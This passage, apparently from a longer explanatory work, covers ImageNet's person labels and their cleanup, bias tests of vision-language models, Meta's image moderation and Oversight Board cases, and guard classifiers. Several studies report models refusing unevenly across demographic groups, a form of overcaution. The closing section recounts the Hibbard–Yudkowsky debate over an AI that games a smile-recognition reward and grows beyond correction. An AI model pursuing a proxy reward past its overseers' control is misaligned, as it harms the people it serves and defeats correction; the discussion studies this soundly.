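For the words that remained, the builders searched for pictures and had workers check them, as they did for whippets. Searches for "Bahamian" mostly returned pictures of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures, and workers agree most readily on those. The builders required more agreement for categories that were hard to depict, but they had so many candidate photographs that some were likely to pass anyway.

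### Excavating AI and ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019, the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these labels to public attention. Their *Excavating AI* describes a photograph of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". A woman asleep on an aeroplane was labelled a "snob", and a man eating a sandwich a "selfish person". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face does not show their academic rank.

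Crawford and Paglen argue that such a dataset assumes every noun has an essence that shows in pictures. They accept that "apple" is fairly uncontroversial, but say that ImageNet treats all nouns alike, even though they range from concrete to abstract and from descriptive to judgmental. In their view, deleting the offensive terms would not fix this, because deciding what pictures of people mean is always political.

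ImageNet Roulette, a website built to show what the labels could do, used a classifier trained only on the person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the program drew a box around each face and added a label. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that an editor at the Verge was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of colour described getting racist slurs. One Black user wrote that every photograph they tried got a racial label, although the program also had "doctor" and "parent" on its list.

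These anecdotes don't show how often the program returned slurs. Its answers were also predictions by Crawford and Paglen's own model, which had to choose a label from its list, like the classifier in the ferret example. The project succeeded as what Paglen calls "a provocation" in *ImageNet Roulette*.

ImageNet Roulette probably had less effect on ImageNet than the headlines suggested. The ImageNet team announced on 17 September 2019, just as the site was going viral, that it would remove about 600,000 images. But Yang and colleagues had started the project in 2018, disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August. The publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement, but most of the work was already done.

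Lyons (2020) shares Crawford and Paglen's aims but criticises their work in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*. He defends JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which he helped to create and which Crawford and Paglen had used to explain the assumptions behind training sets. Lyons replies that his team made JAFFE to test a model of human perception and never claimed that a posed expression revealed what the woman felt. He also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, since they condemned the use of people's photographs without consent and then exhibited the JAFFE photographs without asking the women. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised their own face in the exhibition could have it removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come first, and reports that a photograph showing one of the women later appeared for sale at Getty Images.

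Lyons declares a personal stake, but his point about consent seems right. It doesn't weaken the case against ImageNet's labels, some of which he himself calls "bizarre and demeaning".

### From 2,832 categories to 158

Yang and colleagues first had 12 graduate students from four countries judge the words. The students marked a category "offensive" if it would offend in any context, as slurs do, and "sensitive" if it could offend when misapplied. The instructions gave "Asian", "Christian" and "transgender" as examples of sensitive categories, along with words people would not like applied to themselves, such as "thief" and "underling". Students who were unsure about a category were told to avoid marking it "safe".

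The students found 1,593 unsafe categories, which Ruiz divides into 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The line between the two was unclear. In their announcement, Yang and colleagues list "racist" as offensive because it is a negative description of a person, but under the students' instructions, "thief" was only sensitive. This did not affect the result because the team removed both groups.

The next step was to rate "imageability", a term from psychology for how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each safe category from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless workers, the team mixed in 20 categories with obvious answers, half of them 5 (such as "skier") and half 1 (such as "agnostic"). If x is a worker's rating, t is the obvious answer and n is the number of these test questions the worker answered, then

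Error = √(((x₁ − t₁)² + … + (xₙ − tₙ)²) / n)

The team discarded all ratings from anyone whose error was 2 or more. This rule excluded people who always answered 3, the middle of the scale, because their error would be exactly 2. The team averaged the remaining ratings to score each category and recommended keeping only categories that scored at least 4.

| Step | Categories removed | Categories left | Images left |
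|---|---|---|---|
| All person categories | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Remove unsafe categories | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Remove those scoring below 4 for imageability | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

Only 139 of the 158 categories had at least 100 images, which the team considered enough for further study. ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed the rejected categories from the official download, but gave their number as 2,702. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's figures imply 2,674, which matches the drop in total categories that Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*.

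The 2019 announcement also gave imageability results for the sensitive categories, which the paper left out. Of 2,394 safe or sensitive categories, 219 scored above 4. Only 158 of the safe ones reached 4, so at least 61 sensitive categories were easy to picture, unless the ratings changed between the announcement and the paper. Many people may still object to a label that is easy to picture.

### What imageability misses

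"Daughter" got the maximum imageability score of 5.0 and "sister" got 4.6, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she has siblings. Yang and colleagues suggest that the raters were picturing their own relatives. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70 while "peasant" got 3.36, probably because few raters knew the word "cotter". The team would have preferred to measure whether a category has reliable visual signs, but chose imageability because psychologists already had a tested way to measure it.

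Luccioni and Crawford object that the concept of imageability does not suit computer vision, and note that "friend" and "stranger" are among the 158 labels that were kept. This criticism is convincing. They are less fair when they complain that the "safe" categories still contain pornographic pictures and photographs of people asleep on trains. The pictures are a serious problem, but Yang and colleagues had said that "safe" meant only that the label was not offensive.

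Researchers cannot reliably find the invisible categories by checking which ones a classifier fails to learn. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 safe categories, and it correctly classified 63.8% of test images from the easily pictured categories and 53.0% from the others. Guessing would have been right 0.7% of the time, so the network did well even on categories that people could hardly picture. It recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, in 89% of cases, although no photographs of such people exist. As with some of the 1,000 categories, the network had learned to recognise what the search engines returned, in this case pictures of ancient artefacts.

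### Four defects that better annotation cannot repair

Some of the removed labels were insults. Even if annotators could always tell whom a racist would call by a certain slur, and so applied it consistently, every use of the label would still be an insult.

"Debtor" has a different defect, because a photograph does not show whether someone is in debt. Even more careful annotators would have to guess from the photograph alone. A researcher with access to bank records could make every label true, but a classifier could still learn only what debtors' photographs happened to have in common, such as cheap clothes. Face verification also relies on records, but a good photograph of a face usually contains enough evidence to identify the person.

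Racial labels are often contested as classifications. Crawford and Paglen describe UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces that assigns everyone to one of five groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". They compare this scheme with the one used in apartheid South Africa, where officials sorted people into four groups and reclassified many, some several times. With enough training, annotators could apply either scheme consistently, but their agreement would not show that people really divide into four groups or five. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make such a scheme correct.

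"Selfish person" is a moral judgment. The photograph of the man with the sandwich leaves out nearly everything relevant to it, including whether anyone else was hungry. Bank records would settle whether the person labeled a debtor is one, but more facts might not settle whether this man is selfish. People who knew everything he had ever done could still disagree about how much he owed to others, and even if they all agreed, they might share a prejudice.

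Many labels have more than one of these defects. For example, "alcoholic", applied to a young man drinking beer, is a guess about his health, and people also use the word as a reproach.

Careful annotators can correct the label on a photograph of a lemon marked "lime", since the right label is available and the picture shows which fruit it is. But if they could answer "can't tell" for "debtor" or "selfish person", they would reject nearly every photograph, which would amount to deleting those categories.

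### The case against deleting everything

Crawford and Paglen themselves point out a drawback to deleting these datasets. Many people had already downloaded them and used them to train other systems. If the originals disappear, researchers can no longer trace a system's prejudices to the data behind it. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane similarly argue in *Large image datasets* (2020) that open access to large datasets lets outsiders audit them.

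Yang and colleagues studied who appears in the photographs in 139 ImageNet categories for people. Workers recorded the apparent gender, age and skin colour of people in 13,900 images. On average, 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark", compared with 66.4% for "rapper". The team decided not to release the labels for individual images, because a wrong one could distress the person in the photograph. It planned instead to offer a tool that would give users a more balanced selection of images. The team admits that withholding the labels makes it impossible to measure a model's error rates for different groups on these images.

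This argument is strongest for contested social classifications, because auditors need some record of skin colour to show that a program fails more often on dark-skinned people. It is much weaker for slurs and judgmental labels such as "failure", because auditors can study who got those labels without training a classifier on them. They need only the old list and its images, which an archive with restricted access could provide.

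80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures 32 pixels square, also took its categories from WordNet, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that it was the source of CIFAR-10, another widely used dataset. In 2020 Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among its categories and called for the removal of those categories, but the makers withdrew the whole collection. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that the collection was too large, and its images too small, for people to check the contents. That is a good reason not to trust a partial clean-up, although the makers could have deleted the slurs from the category list without looking at any pictures.

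Copies of a dataset can stay in use after it is withdrawn. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on the full ImageNet or a variant of it. Only one was trained on the cleaned version, although 20 of the models date from after that version came out. Seven variants of EVA-02, the strong classifier in the relabelling studies, were trained on the 2011 version. Engineers normally replace a network's last layer before using it for another task, so these models need not return the old labels, but the labels still helped shape the features the models learned.

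### Do current models still judge people by their photographs?

Users of a vision-language model can type "thief" as easily as "fur seal", so it matters whether the model answers. *FairLens* (2026), which tests judgments about faces in hiring, legal and healthcare settings, holds that a model should abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on predicting bail decisions, a task in which developers might add photographs to the case reports. The models performed poorly and denied bail with very high confidence to people who deserved it. The team improved the results considerably by intervening in the models.

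Some other models refuse often, but at different rates for different groups. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined to answer about people from five demographic groups. Four of them, including GPT-4o-mini, declined at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL declined 35.4% of the time for Black people and 50.8% for Asian people, and Phi-3.5-Vision declined 49.1% of the time for Middle Eastern people and 64.7% for Asian people. The usual reason given in Qwen2-VL's refusals was that one should not judge by appearance, but that applies equally to every group. All six models are small or fairly old, so the newest models may behave differently.

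The setting of a photograph can also affect what models say about the person in it. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) asked models what the person in a picture had been arrested for, although nothing showed that there had been an arrest. One model rightly replied that it could not tell "what, if anything," the arrest was for. Three models were more likely to refuse in this way when the surroundings looked wealthy, and to name a crime when they looked poor. ImageNet's workers made a similar inference when they accepted a costume as evidence that someone was Bahamian.

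*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) told a model to edit photographs so that people looked innocent or criminal. Under the first instructions, a classifier could tell the two sets of pictures apart about 97% of the time. But the model had been adding police placards and mugshot backgrounds, so this accuracy was weak evidence of differences in the faces themselves. Later instructions forbade such props. When the first instructions also specified a Black identity, the model refused 79.3% of requests for a criminal look and 17.3% of requests for an innocent one. This caution is understandable given the stereotype linking Black people with crime, but it was most pronounced for this group.

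The design of a bias test affects what its results mean. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) shows a model two edited versions of one photograph and asks, for example, which person it would feel more comfortable approaching. The model must reply "A" or "B", and the instructions tell it to imitate how people in society might judge, stereotypes included, so a biased answer may accurately reflect other people's prejudice. *CSR-Bench* (2026) allows refusals, but its rules count any statement that the question is hard to answer from appearance as a refusal. A model that said this and then picked someone anyway would apparently get credit for refusing.

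A refusal should also be given for the right reason. "I can't tell from this photograph" is a good answer when the question is whether a man is in debt. It can mislead when the question is whether he is selfish, as it would for the half-baked bagel. It is wrong when the question contains a slur, because it implies that the slur might fit him.

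## Moderating images of nudity, violence and hateful symbols

A social network must either keep or remove every picture its users post, whereas researchers can delete a category such as "debtor" if they decide that a photograph cannot show it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes these decisions using written policies, classifiers and human reviewers. Users who lose an appeal can go to the Oversight Board, a body outside the company that can overrule Meta on individual posts and that publishes its reasons.

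### From a written policy to a removal

Meta's nudity policy bans pictures of uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding and health. Reviewers apply the policy to posts, and engineers train a classifier on their decisions. The classifier then scores each new post higher the more it resembles posts that broke the policy.

Meta's *Breast cancer symptoms nudity*, a reply to the Board, describes two uses of such software. The software can flag a post and queue it for a reviewer, or it can remove the post without human review. Meta relies more on reviewers when it is less confident in the software. A user can appeal against a removal for nudity, and a person normally handles the appeal unless Meta is short of reviewers, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic.

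To illustrate the effect of the thresholds, suppose 100,000 posts show a bare female nipple and the health exception covers 1,000 of them.

| Score out of 100 | Posts that break the policy | Posts that the exception allows |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 80,000 | 300 |
| 80 to 94 | 12,000 | 300 |
| 50 to 79 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Below 50 | 2,000 | 150 |

The company could let the software decide alone, or send the middling scores to reviewers. Suppose that reviewers are right 95% of the time.

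| Arrangement | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | Posts to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes at 95 | 300 | 19,000 | 0 |
| Software removes at 80 | 600 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Software removes at 50 | 850 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Software removes at 95, reviewers judge 50 to 94 | About 328 | 2,850 | 17,550 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 catches 12,000 more violations and wrongly removes 300 more health posts, or one for every 40 additional violations caught. Lowering it again to 50 wrongly removes one health post for every 20 additional violations caught. A company that considered a wrongful removal 30 times as bad as a missed violation would therefore stop at 80, but the pictures can't determine whether 30 is the right number.

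Meta says it typically allows automated removal only where the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. Software can meet that standard and still mishandle rare exceptions. In the example, 99.6% of the removals with scores of 95 or above are correct, compared with 95% for reviewers. But the software removes all 300 health posts in that group, while reviewers would have wrongly removed only about 15.

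### A breast cancer post in Brazil

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* says the picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. In the other three, the nipple was out of shot or covered by a hand. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement.

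Facebook (now Meta) restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case. It admitted a mistake and asked the Board to drop the case. The Board refused, partly because the post had been down during the campaign it was made for. In January 2021 it ruled that the post fell "squarely" within the exception for breast cancer awareness. Instagram's own guidelines did not mention that exception, so users who read only those would have thought such posts were banned. The Board added that inaccurate software would affect women most, since the policy treats male and female nipples differently. It accepted that automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and for intimate images shared without consent, which can do irreparable harm very quickly.

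The Board said the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied that this was the cause. It said the software considers text in a picture but cannot exempt every post with those words because some people misuse them. Meta also said the software had few examples to learn from because breast cancer posts were so rare compared with nudity that broke its rules. This is plausible, but it means the same problem is likely with any rare exception.

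Meta added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines and, in July 2021, improved its software's ability to recognize the topic from text in a picture. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that between 25 February and 27 March 2023 the improved software sent reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives a figure of 1,000 for 21 March to 18 April. The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2024) gives 3,500 for 30 days in 2023, which may be the sum of the other two figures, although they cover different periods. None of these figures shows how many of the posts reviewers then allowed, or how many similar posts the software still removed.

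Meta was still wrongly removing some posts about breast cancer in late 2024. In May 2025 the Oversight Board published 15 more such cases, all from October and November 2024, and Meta restored every post once the Board asked about it. Fifteen appeals cannot show how common these errors are. To find out, the Board had recommended in 2021 that Meta regularly check a representative sample of automated removals. In the Board's view, Meta has never addressed that recommendation.

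### What is visible, what it is for and whether to allow it

A decision about the Brazilian post involves a perceptual question (is a nipple visible?), a contextual one (is this about health?) and an evaluative one (should people be able to post it?).

One can usually tell from a clear photograph whether a nipple is visible, though there are odd cases. Five of the 15 later posts showed mastectomy scars and tattooed nipples, which are pictures drawn on real skin. Six others were illustrations. The 2020 policy covered images of "real nude adults", while the current one also covers digital imagery, whether or not it looks like a photograph. The word "female" is also hard to apply, because a picture of a chest does not always show a person's gender. BetaNews' *Oversight Board recommends Meta change its policies* reports that the Board overturned the removal of posts by a couple, one transgender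 and the other non-binary, and asked for clearer criteria.

Whether a picture is about health depends largely on who posted it and why. The same photograph of a breast could appear in a medical leaflet or on a pornographic website, so a classifier needs more than the photograph to tell the two uses apart. A caption helps, but some cases would still be unclear. The users behind the 15 posts said they wanted to share, among other things, information about cosmetic services for cancer survivors. An advertisement for a nipple tattooist is partly health information and partly marketing, and knowing more about the tattooist might not settle which description matters.

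When Meta wrote the policy, it decided whether people should be able to post such pictures. Its reasons for the ban were that nudity upsets some users and that a ban helps keep out underage and non-consensual images. A reviewer only has to apply the policy, but other people can reject the policy itself. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, argue that the Brazilian removal was not an isolated incident and that the policy is at fault, since it removes nudity by default and makes few exceptions. Their objection would still apply if a classifier followed the policy perfectly.

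The removal of the Brazilian post was an error rather than a borderline case, because Meta and the Board agreed that the nipples were visible, that the purpose was medical and that the policy allowed the post.

### Videos of the dead in Iran

Two cases about violence were less clear. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published on 1 September 2026, concerns videos that users posted on Instagram after a violent crackdown on protests. One showed badly injured and apparently dead people in a Tehran hospital, and the user said they were a journalist documenting crimes by the state. The other came from morgues in Mashhad, and the user hoped it would help families find their relatives' bodies. Meta removed both videos, then restored them when the Board raised the cases.

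Nobody disputed what the videos showed. Meta's policy bans videos of exposed organs and similar injuries "in non-medical contexts", but makes exceptions for people exposing or condemning human rights abuses. Meta said it restored the videos because the captions showed that the users wanted to raise awareness, and because the bodies were in bags in a medical setting.

The second reason seems weak. A hospital is clearly a medical setting, but a morgue full of dead protesters is less clearly one, and the people who wrote the exception probably had surgery in mind. More importantly, the videos' value as evidence of killings does not depend on where they were filmed. Footage of the same bodies in the street would be just as valuable, but the medical exception would not cover it. The exception for raising awareness is closer to the reason for keeping the videos up.

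Meta put the restored videos behind a warning screen and limited them to adults. This option makes the boundary less important, because Meta can restrict a doubtful video instead of removing it or leaving it freely visible. However, restrictions can keep a video from people it is meant to reach. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* covers two videos of sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil, which users had posted to condemn it. The Board agreed that the videos needed age limits and warning screens, but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending them, which made a public awareness campaign harder to run. It also found that Meta's internal guidance appeared to require the removal of some images that users shared only to condemn what they showed.

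Software makes similar mistakes during wars. According to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*, Meta's automated tools removed a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and another that appeared to show Hamas kidnapping a woman. Human moderators restored both.

### Swastikas, runes and a Slavic sun wheel

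Hindus, Buddhists and Jains used the swastika as a religious symbol long before the Nazis adopted it, and history books still need to show the Nazi version. Detecting a swastika in a picture is therefore not enough to determine whether the picture is hateful.

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes how Meta sorts symbols connected with banned groups and ideologies. In the table, a "strike" is a penalty against the user's account.

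| Type of symbol | Example in the decision | Usual treatment | If there is no caption or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notorious, and heavily used by banned groups | None named | Counts as a violation | Removal, with a strike if the symbol is the main focus |
| Mostly used in connection with a banned group or ideology | Kolovrat | Counts as a violation | Removal without a strike |
| Also common in harmless contexts | Odal rune | Specialists judge the context | Removal without a strike |

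The kolovrat, or Slavic sun wheel, is a form of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The Odal rune is a letter of an alphabet that Europeans used until the seventh century, and the Nazis later appropriated it. Meta allows users to discuss or condemn banned ideologies if they make their intention clear. It removes posts whose intention is unclear, including a picture of the rune posted without a caption by someone interested only in old alphabets.

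The Board examined three Instagram posts. One, from 2016, showed a woman whose scarf bore a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army". In the caption, the user expressed pride in being Slavic, called the kolovrat a symbol of "faith, war, peace, hate and love" and hoped that their people would "wake up". Meta considered this a reference to white nationalism. Most of the Board went further and said the post glorified it. A minority disagreed with both interpretations, because Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, and said Meta could have left the post up without recommending it.

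The user made no statement to the Board, so the members may have disagreed partly about what the user meant, which was hidden from them. But they also disagreed about how readily to connect Slavic pride with white nationalism, and about whether the risk of violence justified removal. A truthful statement from the user might not have resolved either of those disputes. Unlike many of ImageNet's annotators, the members were well informed, since they had the policy, the full post and expert research.

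Another post showed a woman in a T-shirt with an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe", wearing an iron cross with a swastika on it. The caption included an Odal rune among symbols that formed a rifle. The Board listed several such signals and said that each might be acceptable alone, but that together they explicitly glorified white supremacy. The last post showed drawings of an Odal rune wrapped around a sword, with a neutral account of the rune's early history. The Board allowed this post because one violent symbol was not enough. It did not say how many signals would be enough, and probably could not have, because there is no obvious number, as with grains in a heap, and some signals weigh more than others.

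Besides classifiers, Meta uses banks of images it has already judged, and software finds further copies of them. *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (Meta, 2025) says that the company automatically detects when an image in a bank starts to match many harmless posts, and then reconsiders the image. This is a sensible safeguard, because a historian and a neo-Nazi can post the same picture. But it reacts only to large numbers of mistakes, so it would probably miss mistakes about a symbol that a small religious group uses.

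Reviewers can also miss context that is in the post itself. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* describes a Brazilian post of several images that celebrated older lesbian couples and used a former slur with pride, which Meta's policy allows. According to the Board, the reviewers judged one image separately from the rest and removed it, although it did not contain the word.

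### Classifiers that read the policy

An older image-safety classifier learns a fixed definition of "unsafe" from its training labels, so changing the policy may require new labels and retraining. A vision-language model can instead receive the policy as text. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a model that takes numbered descriptions of unsafe categories along with a conversation and its image. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the content violates.

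*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for judging images on their own. Its standard policy has nine categories, such as nudity, weapons and animal cruelty, each with one list of what an image may contain and another of what it should not. A company can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other, for example if cannabis is legal in its country. The model returns a rating, a category and a written reason.

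LlavaGuard can place an image in a sensitive category without rating it unsafe. When the team used it to check ImageNet's 1.3 million images, LlavaGuard put about 36,000 in the category for weapons and drugs, mainly because ImageNet has categories such as "rifle" and "tank", but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe.

To test whether models follow a changed policy, Helff and colleagues took images that people had rated unsafe and rewrote the policy to allow the whole category concerned. The correct answer then became "safe". They combined the share of these exceptions that a model got right (E) with its balanced accuracy (A), the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images:

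Policy exception score = 2EA / (E + A)

The paper reports the combined score, from which one can work out E. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe images that the model detected.

| Model | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Exceptions correct (calculated) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, larger version | 91.4% | 90.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 72.9% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
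| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 71.0% | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6% | 50.3% | 100% | 66.9% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision got every exception right because it labeled almost everything safe, which is always the correct label for an exception. Its combined score of 66.9% therefore doesn't show that it applied the policy. The comparison is also unfair, since the model was designed for conversations. ImageGuard failed in the opposite way, detecting most unsafe images but seldom changing its answer when the policy changed.

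LlavaGuard did well on both counts, but it had the advantage of training on images and exceptions from the same collection as the test. The exceptions were also crude. Given the rule "all nudity is allowed", a model only has to recognise nudity and apply the rule. The Brazilian post required a model to recognise that the nudity was medical, and a high score on blanket exceptions is weak evidence that it could do so.

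A written definition seems to help even a general model. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, three different instructions. When asked only whether an image was safe, the model had an F1 score of 0.61 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that are really unsafe. The score rose to 0.68 when the instruction included definitions of the unsafe categories, and to 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own definition.

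### How far the annotators agreed

The ground truth for UnsafeBench came from three of its authors, who used definitions from OpenAI's content policy. Two of them labelled each of 12,932 images "safe", "unsafe" or "not applicable", and the third joined in when they disagreed. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.47, which Qu and colleagues call moderate. Judging by the final labels, chance agreement would be about 37%, so two annotators probably agreed on roughly two images in three. Some of their disagreements must have been about whether an image was too blurred or confusing to judge, because more than a fifth of the images were finally labelled "not applicable". Even so, 0.47 is low for three colleagues who had read the same definitions. The benchmark's scores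 measure agreement with the annotators' majority vote, which was often split.

Scores varied widely by category. GPT-4V scored 0.85 for sexual images and 0.74 for violence, but only 0.42 for hate, where an older classifier, Q16, did best with 0.53. The two models made quite different errors on hate.

| Images in the hate category | GPT-4V | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe images that the model flagged | 42.5% | 16.6% |
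| Hateful images that the model missed | 14.4% | 30.6% |

Q16 has the better F1 score, but a company that mainly wants to catch hateful images might prefer GPT-4V. Both models missed 58 hateful images, including one of a tattooed swastika. Newer models may do better, and missing the tattoo looks like an ordinary failure of perception that more training could correct.

Whether other apparent failures count as errors depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Classifiers trained on photographs often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style, and they generally detected fewer unsafe images as Qu and colleagues gradually turned photographs into oil paintings. The team counted these misses as errors because it had decided to judge images by content, regardless of style. It concedes in a footnote that whether such pictures remain unsafe as art is an open question. A museum using the same classifier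 would consider many of those results correct.

Helff and colleagues report that people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings, 87% of its categories and 81% of its reasons. These figures are not comparable with the kappa of 0.47, because participants saw the model's answer before saying whether they agreed. Someone unsure about an image may accept either "safe" or "unsafe" if it comes with a reasonable explanation.

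### Sexual deepfakes and the EU ban

The most serious problem with an intimate image may be that the person in it did not consent, which viewers cannot tell from the image. In 2025 an Instagram user reported an eight-second AI-generated video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The user said that the woman was a friend who had since closed her account. Meta limited the video to adults but left it up. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, Meta said that when the report came in, it had no indication that the woman was a real person. A report from the woman herself would have been enough to indicate this.

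Meta removes a rune when the user's intention is unclear, but it left up a sexualised video when the woman's consent was unclear. The Board ordered the video's removal and recommended that Meta presume AI-generated sexual impersonations to be non-consensual. Uncertainty about consent would then count against the person who posted the content rather than the person depicted.

Punto Informatico's *Meta deve rimuovere i deepfake sessuali da Instagram* mentions that the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear nude, and on creating sexual deepfakes. The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

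Anyone enforcing a ban of this kind will face cases like the Instagram video. Punto Informatico reports that the Board considered the woman nearly naked, although her underwear appeared only briefly. A bikini may show as much skin, so the amount of skin alone cannot determine whether an image is intimate. It may also be unclear when an image counts as AI-generated, since someone can use AI to remove a person's clothes or merely to brighten a photograph that already shows them undressed.

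Deciding whom a fake image depicts is harder than face verification because no camera photographed anyone, so there may be no record to settle the question. If the maker started from a woman's photographs or put her name in the caption, the image is plainly of her. But a program asked for an imaginary woman may accidentally produce a face that closely resembles a real woman's. Although the maker didn't intend to depict her, her colleagues would still recognise her in the image, and the harm to her could be just as great.

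## A smile detector as a machine's goal: the dispute over molecular smiley faces

When a classifier wrongly removes a post, the user can appeal. A mistake could do far more damage if a powerful machine's goal were to raise the classifier's score, because the machine would change the world in whatever way did so. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a goal of roughly this kind in 2001. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this goal might lead a machine to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

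### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines values instead of rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought rules were always ambiguous, and worried that a superintelligent machine would search them for loopholes like a lawyer. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement for people's happiness and negative reinforcement for their unhappiness, and so learn to do whatever made people happy.

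Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's proposal in the 2006 draft of a book chapter on the risks of AI. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it did, a machine with enough power might make molecular smiley faces instead of making people smile. The objection simplifies the proposal, which also mentioned voices and body language. But it doesn't depend on faces, and Yudkowsky soon added the example of tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Good job!"

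### The exchange of 2006

Hibbard replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not confuse a smiley face with a person. In a later summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

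Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any machine can tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, since the two pictures have different pixels, but it might still classify both as smiles. This seems to answer the charge of contradiction. Similarly, the program that catalogues the safari lodge's sculptures could tell a stone lion from a bronze one, but should still list both as lions.

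Hibbard also pointed out that even a simple network can learn to separate smiley faces from human ones. It can if someone thinks to include smiley faces in the training data and label them "not a smile". Yudkowsky argued that experience would not supply the missing examples either. A weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles, and by the time it can make them, people may no longer be able to correct it.

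By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he suggested that a machine should keep learning what human happiness is and be rewarded when people agree with its classifications. He told Yudkowsky that he now rejected permanently fixed recognition and would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. He added that people agree on classifications well enough to understand each other. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do, and people agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

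This is a good reply for the smiley face itself, which is unusual but not borderline, because hardly anyone who understood the purpose of the classification would hesitate over it. Hibbard admitted that no machine could match everyone's judgement when people disagree. The harder problem is that the machine must also recognise when a person is agreeing. Yudkowsky later objected that the revised machine might mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

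Hibbard suggested further safeguards, such as having the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared such additions to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The comparison is harsh, but each safeguard deals only with a failure Hibbard had already imagined.

### The argument of "Magical Categories"

Yudkowsky set out the objection at length two years later in *Magical Categories* (2008), which begins with a story about the US Army that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise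 the weather.

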